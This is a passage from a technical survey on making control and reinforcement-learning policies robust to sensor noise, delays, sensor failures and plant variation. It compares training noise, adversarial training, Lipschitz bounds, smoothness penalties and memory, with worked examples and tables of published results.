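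Other papers study whether training finds the best controller for the randomized plants. *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2025) gives the first proof that policy gradient can do so for a fixed sample of plants. Nguyen-Le and Matni (2026), in *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis*, extend this proof to training that draws new plants at every step. In their simulations, drawing new plants also produced better and less variable controllers. But their proof requires the plants' coefficients to differ by at most 0.00002, whereas Venkataraman and Seiler varied the gain by up to 40 percent.

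A controller for a wide range of plants may also need memory. *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2026) considers two plants, one that multiplies a quantity by 1.1 at each step and one that multiplies it by −1.1. No fixed multiple of the current reading stabilizes both plants. Subtracting 0.21 times the previous reading stabilizes both, because over two steps each plant multiplies the quantity by 1.21. For ten simulated pendulums with lengths and masses drawn from 0.5 to 5, the cost began to fall substantially only when the controller used the last five readings.

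Memory alone is not enough when the actuator's gain may be either 1.1 or −1.1, so that the same command can push in opposite directions. No single linear controller can stabilize both versions of even a simple drifting quantity, however many past readings it uses. Randomizing the sign of the gain during training therefore cannot produce a robust linear policy. A robust policy would have to be nonlinear, for example by testing which way the actuator pushes and then choosing its response.

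## What does training noise cost, which failures does it miss, and what else can be done?

When training with noise works, the policy responds less to its readings. Bad readings then affect it less, but it is also slower to correct real changes. In the cart-pole experiments, noise in the readings kept policies from learning the task at all.

### Why a quiet controller is a slow one

Let d be how far the plate would be from its target without any corrections, and n the thermometer's error. If the controller and heater together turn each degree in the reading into L degrees of correction, the plate's actual distance from the target is

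x = d − L(x + n)

Solving for x gives

x = S·d − T·n, with S = 1/(1 + L) and T = L/(1 + L)

S is the share of a disturbance that remains after feedback, and T is the share of the sensor error that enters the plant. They always add up to one. For slow changes, Boyd's controller has L = 10, so 9 percent of a disturbance remains and 91 percent of a thermometer error enters the plant.

S and T still add up to one at every frequency, although L depends on how fast the signal varies. They then become complex numbers, which describe timing as well as size, so both can be larger than one in magnitude. For a signal that changes sign at every step, Boyd's controller has S = 2.11 and T = −1.11. Because they add up to one, S and T can't both be close to zero. If a controller ignores its readings in some range of frequencies, T is near zero there and S is near one, so the controller cannot correct disturbances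 in that range.

Suppose the heater's controller smooths its readings to reduce noise. At each step it moves a running estimate a tenth of the way toward the new reading, then uses the estimate in Boyd's formula. The table compares the two versions when the thermometer has a typical random error of 1°F, and separately when the plate suddenly starts to lose an extra 50 W:

| Controller uses | Heater fluctuation from noise | Temperature fluctuation from noise | Largest drop after the heat loss |
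|---|---|---|---|
| Raw readings | 14 W | 1.0°F | 5.0°F |
| Smoothed readings | 1.7 W | 0.5°F | 13.4°F |

Both versions eventually settle 4.5°F below the target. But with smoothed readings, the plate keeps cooling for five steps before the controller catches up.

Training with noise can find a good compromise, but it can't remove the trade-off. Even at LIGO, where the noise and the real motion are mostly at different frequencies, the alignment error nearly tripled. An additional sensor can do more. For example, if a sensor measured the draught directly, the controller could add heat before the plate cooled.

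### Errors in the worst direction

Random noise is a poor substitute for the worst possible error when a policy has many inputs. Suppose a policy receives 100 readings, and one combination of small errors changes its action the most. A random error in n dimensions typically has only 1/√n of its length along any given direction, which is a tenth for 100 readings. Only about one random error in ten million has even half its length along the most harmful direction. Random noise typically has to be about ten times as large as a worst-case error to change the action as much, and noise that large also corrupts the other 99 directions.

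An adversary can also choose when to make each error, as in the obstacle example, where hysteresis was the remedy.

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) adds such an adversary to the training problem. The adversary picks a false reading from a set of readings allowed for the current true state. The policy acts on the false reading, but the plant continues from its true state.

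The follow-up, *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), trains the adversary and the policy in turn. The adversary learns which errors reduce the reward most while the policy is fixed, then the policy learns to cope with the fixed adversary. The paper also cites a finding from the 2020 work that a stationary optimal policy, which applies one fixed rule at every step, need not exist. Adversarial training of a memoryless policy may therefore have no ideal solution.

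Preparing for the worst case can also make a policy worse at handling ordinary noise. Take the drifting quantity again, with its correction of k times the reading, and let an adversary choose any error up to 10. It can simply hold the error at 10, and a weaker response does not reduce the effect of a constant offset. It only adds more drift, so the best choice is k = 1:

| Controller | Best against | Typical distance, worst-case errors up to 10 | Typical distance, random errors of 10 |
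|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | Worst-case errors | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| k = 0.095 | Random errors | 10.3 | 3.2 |

The controller designed for the adversary is only slightly better against it, and three times as bad in ordinary noise. The numbers will differ for other plants, and I don't expect the gap to be this lopsided in general, but the two kinds of training can favor opposite policies.

A simpler approach looks for the error that changes the action most, regardless of its effect on the reward. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Multi-agent Robust and Optimal Policy Learning for Data Harvesting* for simulated aircraft that collect data from ground sensors. A second network searched for this error within 0.05 of each input, and training penalized the resulting change in action. Wu and colleagues tested five such policies with random and adversarial errors and report that the penalty improved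 robustness. But a large change in action isn't always harmful, so this method can also suppress responses the task needs.

### Drifting errors, late readings and broken sensors

*Active Flow Control for Bluff Body Drag Reduction Using Reinforcement Learning* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists noise, broken sensors, delays and missing information as reasons a policy's current readings may not be enough. Training with independent random errors addresses only the noise, and only when the real errors are independent too.

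Successive measurement errors are often not independent. A thermometer's error, for example, may drift as its electronics warm up. Suppose each error is 1°F in size and has a correlation of 0.95 with the one before. Averaging 100 readings then reduces the typical error only to 0.56°F, compared with 0.1°F for independent errors. A policy trained with independent noise would give its average far too much weight. The designer can fix this by giving the training noise the same correlation as the real noise, as Buchli and colleagues did for LIGO. But if the real temperature drifts at the same speed as the error, the policy still can't separate the two well.

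Adding random errors to prompt readings doesn't expose a policy to delay, which causes a different kind of failure. If Boyd's controller receives each reading one step late, the plate's temperature oscillates and never settles. With a delay of two steps, the swings grow by about 14 percent per step. Training noise may help by accident, because it can lead the policy to learn a weaker response. With a correction of 1 W per degree instead of 10, the plate is stable under either delay. It is more reliable to simulate the delay, as Sun and colleagues did for their quadrotors. The policy should also receive its own recent commands, since some of them have not yet affected the readings.

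A broken sensor can be wrong by far more than any plausible noise. If the thermometer fails and reads 0°F, Boyd's formula gives 1,580 W. A heater limited to 150 W would run at full power and heat the plate toward 220°F. A designer can train a policy on failures such as readings that freeze or drop to zero. But if its only thermometer fails, the policy can do little better than fall back on a constant 80 W, so the real solution is a spare sensor.

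### Limits on how fast actions change

Instead of hoping that noise will make a policy smoother, a designer can require it. The usual tool is a Lipschitz bound, which limits how much the action π can differ between any two readings:

|π(y₁) − π(y₂)| ≤ K·|y₁ − y₂|

Boyd's controller has K = 10 W per degree before the heater reaches its limits. The bound covers worst-case errors as well as random ones, since an error of size ε cannot change the action by more than Kε. But K is hard to choose. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) points out that one value cannot suit every region of the input space, so a global bound can rule out the best policy. A local bound allows a different K in each region.

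Al Makdah, Krishnan and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Learning Lipschitz Feedback Policies from Expert Demonstrations*, measured how much accuracy a policy loses under a tight bound on K. They trained policies to copy an expert controller, without reinforcement learning. In one task, the expert's K was 0.51. A policy with K limited to 1 copied the expert exactly, but its performance got worse when the readings contained errors of up to 0.5. A policy with K limited to 0.1 followed the desired path less accurately, but the same errors hardly changed its performance. A second task, with a wheeled robot, gave the same pattern for limits of 50 and 0.5.

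This result calls for caution because Al Makdah and colleagues define robustness as how little performance falls when the sensor readings are wrong. By that measure, a controller that ignores its sensors completely is perfectly robust.

Most reinforcement learning methods penalize steepness during training without setting a strict limit. *DAMP* (2026), a method for training walking humanoid robots, adds the penalty

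E[|∇ log π(a|y)|²]

where π(a|y) is the probability density of action a given reading y, and ∇ is the slope with respect to the reading. For a policy with one input and one action, which draws its actions from a bell curve with mean μ(y) and fixed standard deviation σ, this works out to the average of

(μ′)²/σ²

Small training noise penalizes the square of the policy's slope. A direct penalty does the same, but the designer sets its strength, so it still works on bang-bang tasks, where the noise penalty vanishes. However, a smooth policy may be the wrong one for those tasks.

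A penalty on the policy's slope at single points can miss an abrupt change nearby. In *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*, Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026) found that with one of two learning algorithms, a policy trained with this penalty still jittered on a double pendulum when the readings contained noise of 0.01. They prefer to compare a state with random points around it, within a neighborhood sized by the distance to the next state.

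An earlier version of that method, called L2C2, had barely smoothed anything, and Kobayashi and Yamanaka explain why. L2C2 gave more weight to close points, but in high dimensions nearly all random points are far away. With 100 readings, the largest of the 100 random offsets averages 99 percent of the maximum possible. Its measure of the difference between two policies also leveled off when the difference was large, so training did almost nothing to reduce the worst jumps. It also averaged over all the data, although the steepest places mattered most.

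Their corrected version produced smoother actions on all three simulated tasks with both algorithms, and it raised the reward in five of the six combinations of task and algorithm. On a fourth task, where a four-legged robot should run as fast as possible, stronger smoothing reduced the reward. They also ran ten trials of a fixed sequence of commands on a real four-legged robot. With the smoothed policy, the robot walked more smoothly and used less energy than with an ordinary policy, and it followed the commands about equally well. When they removed the pauses between commands and doubled the sideways speed, the robot fell with the ordinary policy but not with the smoothed one.

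### Comparing consecutive actions

*Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* tests an even simpler penalty, the squared difference between the actions at one step and the next. Besides making motion smoother, this can also reduce sensitivity to sensor errors, because two nearby states can often lead to the same next state. The penalty pulls both of their actions toward the same next action, and so toward each other. The paper proves that the average squared difference between two such actions is at most twice the penalty. This guarantee doesn't cover all nearby states, but in the experiments the policies did become less sensitive to small errors.

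The paper's method, CATS, increases the penalty steadily from zero during training, so the policy can learn the task before it has to be smooth. On a simulated four-legged robot trained with SAC, the ordinary policy scored 3,656, compared with 2,572 when the full penalty applied from the start and 4,251 when it increased gradually.

The next table gives scores for a simulated two-legged walker. All the policies were trained on accurate readings. In the noisy tests, each reading had a random error of up to half its usual standard deviation. CAPS penalizes differences between consecutive actions and between actions in nearby states, ASAP compares actions with predictions from the previous state, and LipsNet++ penalizes the policy's slope and filters its inputs.

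| Method | PPO, accurate | PPO, noisy | SAC, accurate | SAC, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 3,510 | 1,652 | 4,189 | 2,902 |
| CAPS | 3,626 | 2,398 | 4,651 | 3,082 |
| Original L2C2 | 3,342 | 1,554 | 4,413 | 3,492 |
| ASAP | 3,754 | 2,079 | 4,466 | 2,987 |
| LipsNet++ | 2,344 | 2,109 | 4,419 | 3,692 |
| CATS | 4,071 | 2,427 | 4,714 | 3,583 |

Smoothing usually helps in these tests, and it doesn't have to lower the score when the readings are accurate. The uncertainties are often several hundred points, so the results don't reliably rank the best methods. LipsNet++ with PPO keeps 90 percent of its score under noise, but its score without noise is a third below the ordinary policy's.

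### Rewarding regular behavior

You, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning*, take a less direct route. They reward a policy for behavior that is easy to predict from its own past. Their measure, total correlation, is

C = E[log(p(x₁, …, xₙ) / (p(x₁)·…·p(xₙ)))]

where the x's are the actions and an internal summary of the state at each step. It measures how much shorter a description of the whole sequence can be than separate descriptions of every step. A regular walking rhythm scores high, because each stride resembles the last.

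In practice C is too hard to calculate, so the method trains two networks to predict the next summary and the next action from the history. The policy receives extra reward when the predictions are accurate. This should make the policy less likely to react to every small variation in its readings, which is similar to relying on persistent features.

You et al. compared their method with ordinary SAC and three related methods on eight simulated tasks, with 20 training runs each. They added noise only in the tests. Their method had the best combined score with noise in the readings or the actions, and also when they changed the robots' masses slightly. It often scored higher without disturbance too (944 compared with 738 for SAC on a four-legged walking task), so a higher score under noise doesn't by itself show more robustness. On the task of standing upright, their method and SAC scored almost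 the same without disturbance (983 and 985), and theirs still did better under strong noise.

The results were less clear for robot arms, whose tasks are not rhythmic. Averaged over eight tasks, the success rates were:

| Change in the test | Total correlation | Ordinary SAC |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in the actions | 44% | 30% |
| Masses 75 percent larger | 57% | 43% |
| Noise in the readings | 34% | 27% |

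When sensor readings are noisy, the approach's whole advantage comes from two of the eight tasks, and You and colleagues call the methods comparable. The approach therefore seems to help at least as much with changes in the plant as with noisy sensors.

None of these smoothing studies compares its method with training on noisy readings, so a designer choosing between the two has to run that comparison.

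### What memory adds

Memory can sometimes supply information that the sensors miss, which smoothing cannot do. Xia and colleagues simulated the flow past a square body at a Reynolds number of 100, with two jets that could weaken the vortices behind it. Sensors in the wake can follow the vortices as they form, but on a real vehicle the sensors have to go on the body, where they detect the vortices late and incompletely.

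Complete removal of the vortices would cut the drag by about 15 percent. The table gives the share of this possible reduction that each policy achieved:

| Position of the 64 sensors | What the policy received | Drag reduction achieved |
|---|---|---|
| In the wake | Current readings and last command | 102% |
| On the back of the body | Current readings and last command | 56% |
| On the back of the body | Past and current readings | 67% |
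| On the back of the body | Past and current readings, past commands | 97% |

Moving the sensors to the body removed nearly half the benefit, and adding past sensor readings and jet commands to the policy's input restored almost all of it. Past readings alone were not enough because the jets also change the pressure on the body, so the policy needs its past commands to estimate what the vortices are doing.

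A history of 27 steps, about two vortex cycles, worked best. A history of two steps barely helped, and one of 68 steps was noticeably worse than 27, probably because the extra inputs made training harder. With a long enough history, two sensors did about as well as 64.

Memory did not make the policy robust to a change in Reynolds number. When Xia and colleagues raised it to 150 without retraining, the policy with memory achieved only 42 percent of the possible reduction, compared with 74 percent for the memoryless policy with wake sensors. The policy with memory may have learned to interpret its history using the timing of the original vortices. More training at the new value raised the two figures to 78 and 88 percent. The experiment did not test noisy sensors, so it shows that memory can fill in missing information but not how well memory averages out errors.

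Memory adds nothing on some tasks. You et al. gave past readings to policies for a finger-spinning task, and the scores hardly changed, going from 985 to 986 with their method and from 955 to 951 with SAC. The current readings already contained what those policies needed.

### Matching the remedy to the disturbance

A designer can combine many of these remedies, but each adds its own cost or limit:

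| Disturbance | Training or design change that targets it | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Independent random sensor errors | Noise of realistic size in the readings, with memory where possible | Slower correction; learning may fail |
| Slowly drifting sensor errors | Training noise with the same correlation over time | Hard to separate from real slow changes |
| Constant sensor offset | Offsets that last a whole training episode; extra sensors | No cure without other information |
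| Worst-case sensor errors | Adversarial training or a Lipschitz bound | Can worsen performance in ordinary conditions |
| Noise at a boundary between two choices | Hysteresis | The gap must be wide enough for the noise |
| Jittery commands | Smoothness penalties | Can suppress fast responses that the task needs |
| Delay | Realistic delays in training; past commands as inputs | Limits how fast any controller can react |
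| Broken sensor | Simulated failures; spare sensors | Extra hardware |
| Missing measurements | Past readings and past commands as inputs | Harder training; may transfer poorly |
| Steady change in load | Integral action | Makes a biased sensor slightly more harmful |
| New operating point | Scaled inputs; training across operating points | The designer must know what will vary |
| Wrong actuator strength | Random gain changes in training | Higher cost when the actuator is accurate |
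| Other changes in the plant | Training on varied plants | Covers only the variations in the simulation |
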